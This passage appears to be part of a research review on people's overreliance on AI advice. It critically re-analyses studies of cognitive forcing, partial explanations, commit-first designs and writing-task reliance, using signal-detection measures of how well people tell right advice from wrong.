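The researchers warn that they had few cases of wrong advice. Each person saw three in each block of 40, for a total of 258 decisions per design, all about the same nine pairs of faces. Across participants, each pair appeared in every design, so differences in difficulty between pairs should not favour either design. d' was 2.13 with the verdict shown at once and 2.03 in the conditional design. If we treat the decisions as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13, so the data are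 compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.35 to a gain of about 0.15 from the conditional design. A gain as large as User A's 0.9 is very unlikely.

The change in the acceptance threshold, c, is clearer. It fell from −0.49 to −0.70, a drop of more than three standard errors, which means people became more willing to agree with the AI in the end. These standard errors understate the real uncertainty, because there were only nine pairs and other AI errors might be easier or harder to notice.

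### How wrong advice affects sensitivity

The same research group had run three other experiments with the same face recognition model, always showing its verdict immediately. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found that people did worse when the verdict was wrong, by about 19% in the first experiment (94 people) and 29% in the third (75 people). Sensitivity in a signal detection analysis was also lower on pairs with wrong verdicts.

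Sensitivity here means how well people tell matching faces from non-matching ones, so it is a different d' from the one that describes how well they tell right advice from wrong. The two are closely related, though. When the AI is right, calling a matching pair a match means accepting its verdict, and when the AI is wrong, it means rejecting it. If people treat verdicts of "match" and "no match" alike, then

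sensitivity when the AI is right = 2z(H)

sensitivity when the AI is wrong = −2z(F).

Half the sum of the right-verdict and wrong-verdict sensitivities is z(H) − z(F), which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. The wrong-verdict sensitivity minus the right-verdict sensitivity, divided by four, is the acceptance threshold, c. A large drop in sensitivity when the verdict is wrong therefore shows that people tend to agree with the AI, but does not by itself show that they are bad at judging its advice.

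In the third experiment, people saw the verdict and a score of how similar the two faces were. The score multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.36 when the verdict was right and by about 0.73 when it was wrong. The correct decision on a wrong verdict is to reject it, so the score multiplied the odds of accepting a verdict by about 1.36 whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people did better on right verdicts because they had become better at telling the faces apart, and cite the rise in their sensitivity on those pairs. But sensitivity on those pairs rises whenever people accept more right verdicts, even if they accept more wrong ones too.

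The first experiment changed only what people believed about the AI. The researchers told participants that it was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, although its real accuracy was about 93% throughout. With the lower figure, the odds of accepting right verdicts fell by 17% and the odds of accepting wrong ones by about 31%. Many forcing steps have a similar effect, but people can't use a false accuracy figure to work out which verdicts to doubt. The two reductions did not differ reliably from each other, and neither was significant when the researchers tested right and wrong verdicts separately.

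Some of the loss of sensitivity also comes from the faces, because people and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same ones. In the conditional design, people's first answers, given before seeing any verdict, were wrong for 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 10.6% of the others. By the formulas above, their sensitivity was about 1.3 on the pairs that the AI got wrong and 2.5 on the others. When people saw the verdict at once, it was about 1.1 and 3.1. Around 60% of the difference in sensitivity was therefore present before the AI could have influenced anyone, so comparing decisions under right and wrong advice exaggerates the harm that wrong advice does.

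### Why first answers make the groups hard to compare

Nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for people who see the advice at once, because both rates depend on a first answer and these people don't record one. Comparing RAIR in the commit-first group with the plain rate of agreement in the other group can be very misleading, as the face-matching data show.

| | Agreement when AI right (H) | Agreement when AI wrong (F) | d' | c |
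|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before seeing any verdict | 89% | 26% | 1.90 | −0.30 |
| Verdict shown at once, all pairs | 94% | 28% | 2.13 | −0.49 |
| Conditional design, final answers, all pairs | 96% | 38% | 2.03 | −0.70 |
| Conditional design, only pairs where the verdict appeared | 59% | 16% | 1.22 | 0.38 |

The last two rows describe the same final decisions by the same people. Comparing the last row with the second would suggest that deciding first made people much more reluctant to accept advice and reduced their discrimination by almost half. Comparing the third row with the second shows that it made them slightly less reluctant and hardly changed their discrimination. Kokje and colleagues noticed the reversal. Agreement with right advice was significantly lower in the conditional design when they counted only the verdicts people saw, but overall agreement was higher when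 they included the cases in which the first answer already matched.

They also report that the conditional design leads to better decisions when the AI is wrong, if we leave out the cases where people made the AI's mistake on their own. This comparison is unfair because it removes people who would have been wrong anyway from only one side. Some of those who saw the verdict at once would have made the same mistake alone, but nobody can tell which ones, so they stay in the calculation.

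Another limitation is that even before seeing a verdict, people agreed with the AI much more often when it was right, because they could recognise faces. This alone gives the d' of 1.90 in the first row. Most of the d' in the next two rows therefore reflects people's own skill at the task, and only a small part could come from how they handled the advice.

A fairer comparison uses Berger and colleagues' method of comparing groups, with the first answers standing in for a group that works without AI. When people saw the verdict at once, they gave up their own answer in about 43% of disagreements when the AI was right and 4% when it was wrong. In the conditional design, the figures were 59% and 16%. The 4% is very imprecise because it comes from a difference of only seven decisions, but both rates are higher in the conditional design, and the threshold for accepting advice again appears to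 have dropped. This may be because announcing a contradiction and asking for a new decision makes the advice harder to ignore.

In the conditional design, people's first answers also determine which advice they see. The AI was right in 92.5% of all pairs but in only 64% of the contradictions, because most of its right verdicts agreed with the person and so weren't shown. If people had made half as many mistakes on the pairs the AI got right, it would have been right in only 47% of contradictions. RAIR and RSR would then measure reactions to a different, less reliable set of advice. This also applies when the interface always shows the advice, since RAIR and RSR use only the disagreements.

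*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* shows an extreme version of this problem. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI always recommended the other one. The AI was therefore right only when the participant was wrong, so participants who knew more received less accurate advice. The researchers acknowledge that this design cannot establish whether people respond to the AI's accuracy, because that accuracy depended entirely on their first answers.

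Researchers could collect a first answer from every group without making it part of the decision. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which everyone works through all the cases alone, then again with the AI's help. If half of the participants also had to commit to an answer again just before seeing the advice, researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR for both halves. People may remember their earlier answers, though, in which case even those who see the advice at once will have partly committed themselves.

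### Radiologists reading X-rays

Experts may react differently from paid online participants because they have their own ways of working and much more knowledge to check the advice against. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 40 X-rays of dogs to 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

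Overall accuracy was 91% in the group that saw the AI's assessment immediately and 90% in the group that decided first, compared with 94% for the AI. The study also reports accuracy separately for right and wrong advice on the findings that radiologists usually agree on.

| Findings with low expected disagreement | Accuracy when AI right (H) | Accuracy when AI wrong | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
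| Assessment shown at once | 96% | 62% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| Provisional diagnosis first | 94% | 66% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

Deciding first lowered the radiologists' agreement with right advice by two points and with wrong advice by four. Their discrimination hardly changed, and rounding alone could explain the small drop in d'. Like User B, they became slightly less willing to agree with the AI. Even the four-point fall in F is uncertain, because the standard error for accuracy under wrong advice was 4 points in the smaller group. The high values of d' are also due in large part to the task. Only about 7% of the findings were present and every answer started as "no", so a radiologist who left most answers unchanged would agree with the AI most of the time.

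Fogliato and colleagues measured the AI's influence without relying on first answers. The interface flagged a finding with a red triangle if the AI's confidence in it was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that cut-off should look almost equally suspicious on the X-ray, so a sudden jump at 60% in how often radiologists report a finding shows the effect of the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's assessment immediately and 11 points when they made their own diagnosis first. Deciding first therefore roughly halved the influence of the flags, although this method does not show whether it weakened good flags less than bad ones.

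The effect also depended on how serious the finding was. For findings that were not critical to the animal's health, radiologists reported 76% of those the AI flagged when they saw its assessment at once and 65% when they decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings whatever the order. If so, a forcing step adds less where people already think carefully.

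Radiologists who decided first changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where it had differed from the AI's. In the face-matching experiment, people changed 44% of such answers. Professional confidence may explain some of the gap, but the interfaces also differed. The face-matching participants had to make a new decision whenever the AI disagreed with them, whereas the radiologists could move on without reconsidering any of the 33 findings. This may be why deciding first made the radiologists less inclined to agree with the AI and the face-matching participants more inclined. Discrimination did not clearly improve in either study or in the rearrest study.

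The radiologists who decided first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They found its assessments less useful but did not spend significantly longer on each image. If they treated their provisional diagnosis as final, seeing the AI's assessment afterwards gave them little reason to check it.

Adding an explanation after people have committed to an answer may not help much either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a multi-stage study with abstract visual puzzles in which revealing the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but adding an explanation only made people more confident. However, the same paper reports that in a separate study with LSAT questions, explanations from a language model led to the highest rates of agreement with right predictions and recovery from wrong ones. What people can learn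 from an explanation may therefore matter more than whether they see it before or after deciding.

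## Leaving the explanation incomplete

Designers can also build the forcing step into the explanation, by showing only part of it and leaving the user to work out the rest. Sander de Jong, Ville Paananen and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They were concerned that explanations can make people careless, and hoped a partial one would get them thinking about the problem again. A partial explanation keeps the conclusion and removes some of the reasoning, whereas the advice in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment left out the answer.

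### Shortest paths and short texts

In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines that each have a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short pieces of text. In both, a suggested solution came with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. According to *AI Watchdog*, the full explanation showed the complete solution and the partial one showed some of it.

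People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one. This fits poorly with the idea behind the design, that people judge better when they have to think harder, because the partial explanation left them more to do than the full one. The partial explanation's advantage over none is not clear evidence that effort helps either, because a partial explanation adds information as well as work.

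Both comparisons concern wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether people became better judges or only stricter ones, but the shortest-path task does give a reason to expect better discrimination. To show that a suggested route is wrong, a person only has to find one shorter route. If the suggestion is right, no shorter route exists, so more searching will give her no reason to reject it unless she adds up wrongly. Extra searching should therefore lower F and leave H about the same, as with User A. There is less reason to expect better discrimination when people correct a text. A suggested correction can be wrong because it leaves a mistake in place, and an explanation of the AI's changes would not mention a mistake the AI had missed, so the user has to know the spelling or the rule herself.

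### The same information in a harder form

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to separating effort from information in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (a 10 by 10 grid), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Participants first practised with feedback, alone and then with the AI.

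Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either drawn on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right" and so on). When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so people could tell whether the suggestion was right by following the route and checking for walls.

The table shows how much higher the odds of accepting wrong advice were under the first condition in each row than under the second. These figures are converted from the published estimates, which appear to be log-odds.

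| Comparison | Mazes | Odds of accepting wrong advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only vs drawn route | Easy | 1.2 times | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Exit only vs drawn route | Medium | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Exit only vs drawn route | Hard | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written route vs drawn route | Medium | 5.1 times | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written route vs drawn route | Hard | 5.1 times | 2.0 to 13 |
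| Exit only vs route that stops at the wall | Hard | 28 times | 3.7 to 213 |
| Drawn route vs route that stops at the wall | Hard | 4.4 times | 0.6 to 37 |

The drawn route clearly helped only in the hard mazes, because people could find their own way out of an easy maze almost as quickly as they could follow the line.

The written route held the same information as the drawn one but took more work to use, and people who had it accepted wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. They evidently did not do the extra work. But a written route is easier to skip than a forcing step, so this result does not rule out a benefit from effort that the interface requires. The researchers also did not randomise people between the two groups. They recruited the people with written routes later and compared them with participants from the first experiment.

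Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefit when they choose whether to accept the suggestion, solve the maze themselves or check the AI's route. A drawn route makes checking easier, and they propose that forcing makes accepting more burdensome. This explanation fits some forcing designs better than others. A 30-second wait adds the same delay whether a person then checks the advice or accepts it, so it makes accepting relatively more burdensome only if she uses the wait to think.

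### Gaps that give the error away

The third maze experiment also included an incomplete explanation, which did even better than the complete one on the estimates above, although the interval includes zero difference. This does not clearly contradict de Jong and colleagues' finding, because the route was incomplete only when the AI was wrong. The drawing stopped where the AI had crossed a wall, so a user who noticed that the line never reached an exit could tell there was an error without tracing the route.

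Another version coloured the route blue from the wall onwards. It required almost no thought and had the best result of all, as nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw it and 16 saw the broken line, and the researchers added both groups after the earlier experiments. The blue-line group saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent.

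Real AI systems can rarely mark the point where their reasoning fails, and if they could, they would not need a person to find it. The mazes still show the best case, in which nearly all the benefit comes from that information.

### Did people still accept good advice?

The maze experiments measured overreliance but did not report H. In an unplanned analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that in the hard mazes the drawn route also raised accuracy over all questions, which limits how far H can have fallen.

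The AI was right on 12 of the 15 test questions and wrong on three, so the total score could rise only if any fall in H was less than a quarter of the gain on the questions where the AI was wrong. If accuracy on those three questions rose by 20 percentage points, H fell by less than five points, if it fell at all. That suggests people got better at telling good advice from bad, though people who had been accepting nearly all the right advice could lose a few points of H just by accepting less advice overall.

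Results differ for explanations that are harder to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but made no detectable difference to how often people overrode wrong advice. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d') rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, so they mostly became a little readier to accept whatever the AI suggested.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory that accounts for both results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. Mazes and graphs are exceptions. The theory is a reason for caution about the suggestion in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* that partial explanations could be valuable in medical diagnosis, because a doctor cannot check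 a diagnosis by following it to its end, as she could a path through a maze. The experiments also give no reason to remove part of a full explanation when one is available.

The maze results may overstate how much explanations help. Before the maze experiments, the same researchers had planned two studies in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages, with the text behind the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped well short of the planned number of participants. They suspected that the task was too easy, since many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text for the answer. That is plausible and fits their theory, but they demonstrated the effect on a task they chose after another had failed to show it.

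### Combining effort and information

The fourth maze experiment varied both the incentive for effort and the explanation. Each of 114 people did half of the hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. Half of the participants saw drawn routes and half saw only the suggested exit. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.5 times higher with the small bonus than with the large one, and about 12 times higher without the drawn route than with it.

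So effort mattered, but a checkable explanation seems to have mattered more than even a fiftyfold rise in the bonus. The bonus's effect makes sense because people can solve a maze without help if they try hard enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the route in separate models, and neither tests whether a bonus works better when there is a route to check. A bonus is also not a forcing function, since it gives people a reason to think without interrupting them.

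Buçinca and colleagues did use forcing, and they gave the same kind of explanation in every AI design, so any gain must come from what people did with the information. People seemed to get better at telling good advice from bad when choosing the ingredient, which they could check, but not when making the whole decision, which was uncheckable for them. This is the best sign in these experiments that forced effort itself helps when people can check the advice. But it is a modest sign, because the gain could be due to chance and the two scores differ in other ways besides how easy they are to check.

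A cleaner experiment would assign forcing and a checkable explanation independently, which takes four groups. If forcing only gets people to use information they already have, it should raise d' when they have the checkable explanation and only make them accept less advice when they don't. If effort helps by itself, forcing should raise d' with or without the explanation.

*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment that favours effort more strongly than the mazes do. People showed better discernment when an AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations or no feedback. Like a partial explanation, a question contains less of the answer than a full explanation and leaves more for the user to work out. But a well-aimed question also gives people information by showing them where to look.

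### Hard problems and reluctant thinkers

The remaining argument for partial explanations is that people often ignore full ones. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that in many cases participants spent little time on the explanations they were given. A shorter, incomplete explanation might hold attention better. In de Jong and colleagues' tasks, however, full explanations still had the advantage, even if people skimmed them.

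How people responded also depended on how hard the problem was. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong recalls that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is the opposite of what would best prevent errors. A doctoral thesis by Zhang found people especially prone to overreliance on challenging decisions, and in the maze experiments, when the AI gave no explanation, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 50 times higher for medium mazes than for easy ones. The drawn route helped most in the hard mazes, where people would have had the most trouble reasoning on their own.

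The evidence on Need for Cognition is less consistent. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in it benefited more from explanations and performed better. In the maze experiments, the trait made no clear difference in the hard mazes, and an unplanned analysis of the medium ones suggested that the drawn route helped people low in Need for Cognition more. Even people who dislike thinking may follow a line on a maze because it is so easy, whereas a graph requires them to do sums, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

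People also seem to want explanations they can check easily. In the last maze experiment, 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth about two cents, for a drawn route than for a written one. Participants in the meal-planning experiment, by contrast, found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones. De Jong expects that difference to matter at work, where tools that slow people down must compete with tools that do not.

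## Forcing in writing tasks

In most experiments so far, the AI gave a short answer that people could accept or reject. When an AI drafts a text, people can keep some sentences, rewrite others and add their own, so they may accept a mistake in a draft that they have otherwise improved. Two experiments have tested forcing on writing tasks. In the first, forcing had no detectable effect on how well people told sound text from invented text. In the second, one kind of prompt did better than another, but not clearly better than no prompt. Both findings depend on how the researchers decided whether someone had accepted a text.

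### What it means to accept a text

The simplest method is to record what people copy, but this misses some of their use of AI. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues asked employees of a large company to write replies with the help of AI suggestions, and logged each click on a copy button beside the suggestion. Raters compared the replies with the suggestions and judged that people had used the AI's words or ideas in 142 of 272 replies. In 45 of those 142, the person had never clicked the button. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports a similar gap for essays. Direct copying was rare, but 64% to 94% of participants with access to a language model, depending on the condition, wrote sentences that overlapped with its replies.

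Other researchers measure how similar the final text is to the AI's draft. *PaperTrail* (2026) counts the words a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text, and then calculates

reliance = 1 − (word edits) / (number of words in the longer text).

An unedited draft gets a reliance score of 1. The score can badly misrepresent what someone accepted. A writer who corrects a 100-word draft by inserting "not" into its main claim still scores 0.99. If she instead keeps a wrong ten-word answer and adds thirty words of her own, she scores 0.25, although she has accepted the whole mistake.

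Newer measures deal with some of these problems. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) looks for word sequences shared by the AI's text and the final text, excluding any the participant had first typed into the prompt, and adds a second measure that matches passages by meaning to catch paraphrase. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives more weight to correcting a fact or rewriting a claim than to polishing a phrase. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes similarity measures to show how far AI suggestions shape a person's writing. All of these measure how much of the AI's text survives, whether or not it was right, so they mix H with F.

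To tell whether people are rejecting bad advice or just accepting less advice overall, researchers need to know which parts of the draft are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to do tasks such as summarising an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen, using a chatbot instructed to make particular mistakes and defend them if challenged. They planted 11 errors in the summary task and 20 in the trip task, and measured overreliance as the share that remained in the final text. On the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. People who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

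This score is a version of F, and it has no matching H. Someone who writes two sentences, or never asks the chatbot about the topics it gets wrong, will score as well as someone who checks every claim. Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, 15 right and five wrong. One writer keeps all the right claims and two of the wrong ones. Another cuts the draft in half without checking it and keeps eight right claims and two wrong ones. Both have an F of 40%, but H is 100% for the first writer and 53% for the second. Counting the right claims too would show this difference and give researchers 20 decisions from each text instead of one.

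Neither forcing experiment counted claims this way. Ashktorab and colleagues judged whether people had used any part of a suggestion, and the other experiment asked people to comment on a draft instead of editing it.

### Answering questions from a document

Ashktorab and colleagues ran their experiment with 34 employees of a multinational company that wanted to train a chatbot to answer staff questions about benefits, travel and leave. To produce training examples, each participant read eight conversations between an employee and a support agent and wrote the agent's next reply. They had a reference document, about 555 words long on average, and a reply suggested by a language model, which they could submit, edit or ignore. They were instructed to check the suggestion against the document.

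The researchers picked four of the eight suggestions to contain invented content that sounded relevant but had no support in the document. In one, the AI said that employees could use the company credit card for a hotel on a personal trip, when the right answer was to use their own card.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of three forcing steps, which appeared in half of the participant's tasks:

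- **Formulate** was a commit-first design. The participant wrote a reply, then saw the AI's suggestion beside it and could submit either one or a combination.
- **Read first** showed the document before the conversation and the suggestion.
- **Highlight** coloured the sentences in the document that were most similar to the suggestion.

Highlighting adds information without interrupting the user, so it is more like an explanation than a forcing step. It also seems to have worked poorly, as one participant complained that it almost never marked the part of the document that contained the answer.

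Four of the researchers rated the replies without knowing which design had produced them. They scored each reply's quality from 0 to 6 by answering six yes-or-no questions about whether it was faithful to the document, accurate and complete compared with a model answer. They also judged whether the participant seemed to have used the suggestion.

| | Sound suggestions | Suggestions with invented content |
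|---|---|---|
| Participant used the suggestion | 92% | 13% |
| Quality of the reply (0 to 6) | 5.77 | 4.34 |

Participants were already good at telling sound suggestions from invented ones. Their H of 92% and F of 13% give a d' of about 2.5, compared with less than 1 in the meal-planning and law-test experiments. One reason may be that they had everything they needed to check a suggestion in front of them. The suggestions also came from Flan-T5-XXL, a much weaker model than current ones, and invented suggestions from current models may be harder to spot.

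The rating method probably inflates d' as well. Someone who wrote a correct reply from the document without using the AI would often produce wording similar to a sound suggestion, and raters might have counted the suggestion as used. This is very unlikely with an invented suggestion.

Forcing had little room to improve on these figures. People used invented content in about 18 of 136 replies, across three designs and tasks with and without forcing. Judging from the published statistics, forcing changed the overall use of suggestions by less than one percentage point, averaged over the designs. It changed the gap between H and F by about four or five points in one direction or the other (p = .54), with a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment therefore found no sign of a change in discrimination or acceptance threshold, but it could have missed a moderate change in discrimination.

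### Why forcing did not offset the harm

Invented content lowered the quality of replies by 1.43 points. Ashktorab and colleagues predicted that forcing would reduce this loss, but it did not change the loss significantly. Even if forcing reduced the loss, the reduction at the top of the margin of error would be less than two-thirds. Over all the tasks, quality was about 0.3 points higher with forcing (p = .079).

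Nearly half of the loss must have a cause other than accepting invented content. Even if the 13% who used it had all scored zero, the average would have been 5.0 instead of 4.34 had everyone else written replies as good as those for the sound suggestions.

One possibility is that people who rejected a bad suggestion had no good draft to start from. The questions with invented suggestions may also have been harder than the others, since they were the same four for every participant. Forcing could not remove either difficulty. One of the four asked about the length of maternity leave, and the model answer was that the agent did not know and the employee should ask her manager. To get this right, participants had to notice that the document has no answer, which is hard with or without an AI.

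Some people who accepted invented content copied it exactly or with small edits, some cut part of it, and others kept the wrong answer and added the right one. On the hotel question, one person told the employee she could use the company card, then said she should book with her personal card. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people often added the AI's text to replies that were already correct, and regard this as a possible drawback of forcing.

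The Formulate design makes it easy to submit conflicting statements, because people have two finished replies in front of them and can submit both. In a multiple-choice task, someone who answers first and then sees a different answer has to choose between them. Someone writing a text can keep both, which leaves the reader with a contradiction. Asking people which of two conflicting statements is right might prevent this, but the experiment did not test that.

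Committing to an answer first did not always protect people's own judgement. One participant initially wrote that they did not have the information, but after seeing the invented suggestion, they submitted a paraphrase of it without clicking the copy button.

### Can effort at one step increase reliance at the next?

The designs had different effects on how many suggestions people used (p = .008). People in the Formulate group used the AI more in tasks without forcing than in tasks with it. Without forcing, they used 61% of suggestions, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Since half the suggestions were sound, a person with perfect judgement would have used 50%. So in the tasks without forcing, the Formulate group accepted at least 23% of the invented suggestions, and the Highlight group rejected at least 15% of the sound ones.

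Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that writing a reply from scratch was so tiring that people compensated by relying on the AI in the other tasks. One participant commented, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". If this explanation is right, forcing may move overreliance to the next task instead of reducing it. Experiments in which the same people work with and without forcing would also exaggerate its benefits, because the forced tasks make people do worse on the others.

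The evidence for this account is thin. The difference between 61% and 42% comes from two groups of about 11 people and is not significant after correction (p = .09). More importantly, every participant had forcing in some tasks, so there is no baseline for how much they would have used the AI if they had never met a forcing step. The Formulate group may have used the AI less when they had to write first, as in other commit-first designs, and their normal amount in the other tasks. The analysis also leaves out task order. Compensation should appear only after a forced task, so comparing unforced tasks before and after the first forced one would test for it directly.

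They recommend using forcing only when the AI is not highly confident. This is in tension with their own explanation, since they think occasional forcing made people rely more on the AI in the remaining tasks. The recommendation would still work if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, because the extra reliance would then be mostly on sound suggestions.

### Questions about an AI's plan

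Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on execution plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show for carrying out a request. They recruited 214 people online to review five pieces of AI writing, each with a plan and a draft that followed it. GPT-4o generated the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same text.

Two of the five tasks had no planted error. One was a short library notice that served as a warm-up, and the other was an essay in favour of importing prescription drugs. The other three each had one error in the plan, which carried over into the draft:

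- In a report on user reviews of an app, one step told the AI to emphasise the positive comments, although many reviews were negative.
- In a summary of a council meeting for the mayor, the plan left out the follow-up actions that the task asked for.
- In a news summary, the plan included irrelevant steps.

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. What they did next depended on which of four groups they were in. The control group only clicked a button to proceed. The assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from suggested options or writing their own. The what-if group chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises. Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it, with the chance of a bonus for good feedback.

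The researchers compared the feedback with the list of planted errors. Feedback that missed a planted error counted as overreliance. On the two sound tasks, feedback that wrongly rejected the plan or draft counted as underreliance. Accuracy was the share of all five tasks on which the feedback was right. Ghosh and colleagues plot the rates as bar charts and describe in the text how they rank.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
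|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Third | Between the extremes | Highest |
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |
| What-if | 50 | Lowest | Highest | Second highest |
| Both | 59 | Second | Between the extremes | Second lowest |

Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons on each measure, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After this correction, the only significant differences were that the assumptions group had higher accuracy (p = .04) and lower overreliance (p = .008) than the what-if group. The published statistics imply a gap of about 12 percentage points in accuracy and 15 to 19 points in overreliance. No difference in underreliance was significant.

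None of the three prompts differed significantly from no prompt on any of these measures. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the significant difference was with the what-if group, which had the highest overreliance of all. Part of that gap could therefore come from the what-if prompt increasing overreliance.

The tests also treat a participant's answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues ran a second analysis that allows for repeated answers and for differences between people, but its results are hard to interpret. Adjusted accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if, the reverse of the order in the raw results. Adjusted accuracy is also higher on the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower.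 The model probably has its outcome coded backwards, so that 33% is the rate of mistakes.

If so, the odds of a mistake with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with no prompt (p = .002), which would be the best evidence in the experiment that the prompt helps. But a corrected comparison of the same two groups gives p = .33 for a 19-point gap, while the gap between the assumptions group and the group with both prompts is only nine points and has p = .06. The researchers may have mixed up the labels for two of the groups. Until they clarify the coding and the labels, readers cannot tell from this analysis whether the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

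### Did the assumptions prompt improve judgement?

The order of the groups is encouraging, because the assumptions group had less overreliance (lower F) and less underreliance (higher H) than the control group. The pattern resembles User A's, with a small gain in H as well.

The scoring method is another reason to take the result seriously. In most earlier experiments, people could reject wrong advice without knowing what was wrong with it. Here, they had to name the planted error to avoid a mark for overreliance. On the sound tasks, claiming a nonexistent fault counted against them. A general increase in fault-finding should therefore have raised underreliance more than it lowered overreliance.

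But the evidence on underreliance is very limited. Each person judged only two sound texts, so the experiment compared just 90 judgements in the assumptions group with 120 in the control group. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 12 or 13 points, and the prompt could have raised underreliance by several points without the experiment detecting it. One of the two texts was also the warm-up notice, a 45-word announcement of three library upgrades that gives readers little to doubt.

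The texts meant to be sound also had flaws. The essay on drug imports, which participants were to imagine presenting to a health ministry, cites its figures from a named text file that the ministry's officials would not have. A reviewer might object to that, and the scoring could treat her objection as a wrong rejection. The draft summary of the council meeting says that the motion passed unanimously, while the transcript records only that it carried. Someone who caught that mistake but not the missing follow-up actions would count as overreliant. Hand-coding against a list of planted errors penalises people for noticing other errors, so a prompt that made people read more closely could look less effective than it was.

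The assumptions prompt also supplied information, because it included suggested assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, one of them meant as a distractor. For the step that told the AI to emphasise positive reviews, the suggestions included "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive", which comes close to pointing out the planted error. People who picked that step may have found the error because of this hint rather than by thinking harder. Participants tried more than one step on average, so quite a few probably saw the hint. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare this version with one that asks for assumptions but offers no options.

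The what-if prompt gave no such hints. It asked people to imagine that a step fails, which shows how much the plan depends on that step but may not show whether the plan is right. A step that tells the AI to emphasise positive reviews might be critical to the plan and still be a bad idea. In a separate study, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom said the prompt "helped to see the importance of each plan step". Seeing that importance could as easily increase confidence in a bad step as expose it. Asking what a step assumes is closer to asking whether it suits the task.

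Neither question helps much when a step is missing, because both direct attention to the steps on the screen. People have to go back to the instructions to find the gap in the council summary. The interviews suggest that the questions may help indirectly, because people often reread the source material while answering them, even if they had barely looked at it before.

The group that answered both questions had the same assumptions prompt, so if the prompt was effective, they should have benefited too. They came second on accuracy and on underreliance, but did not differ significantly from any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second exercise divided people's attention too much. The assumptions prompt may also have a smaller effect than it appeared to have in the group of 45 people who received it alone.

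### Changing one's mind and feeling helped

The assumptions group changed their ratings of the draft's readiness more often than the control group (p = .03), but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for individual differences. It is also weak evidence of better judgement, because the researchers counted any change, whether a person lost confidence in a good essay or noticed a flaw in a bad report.

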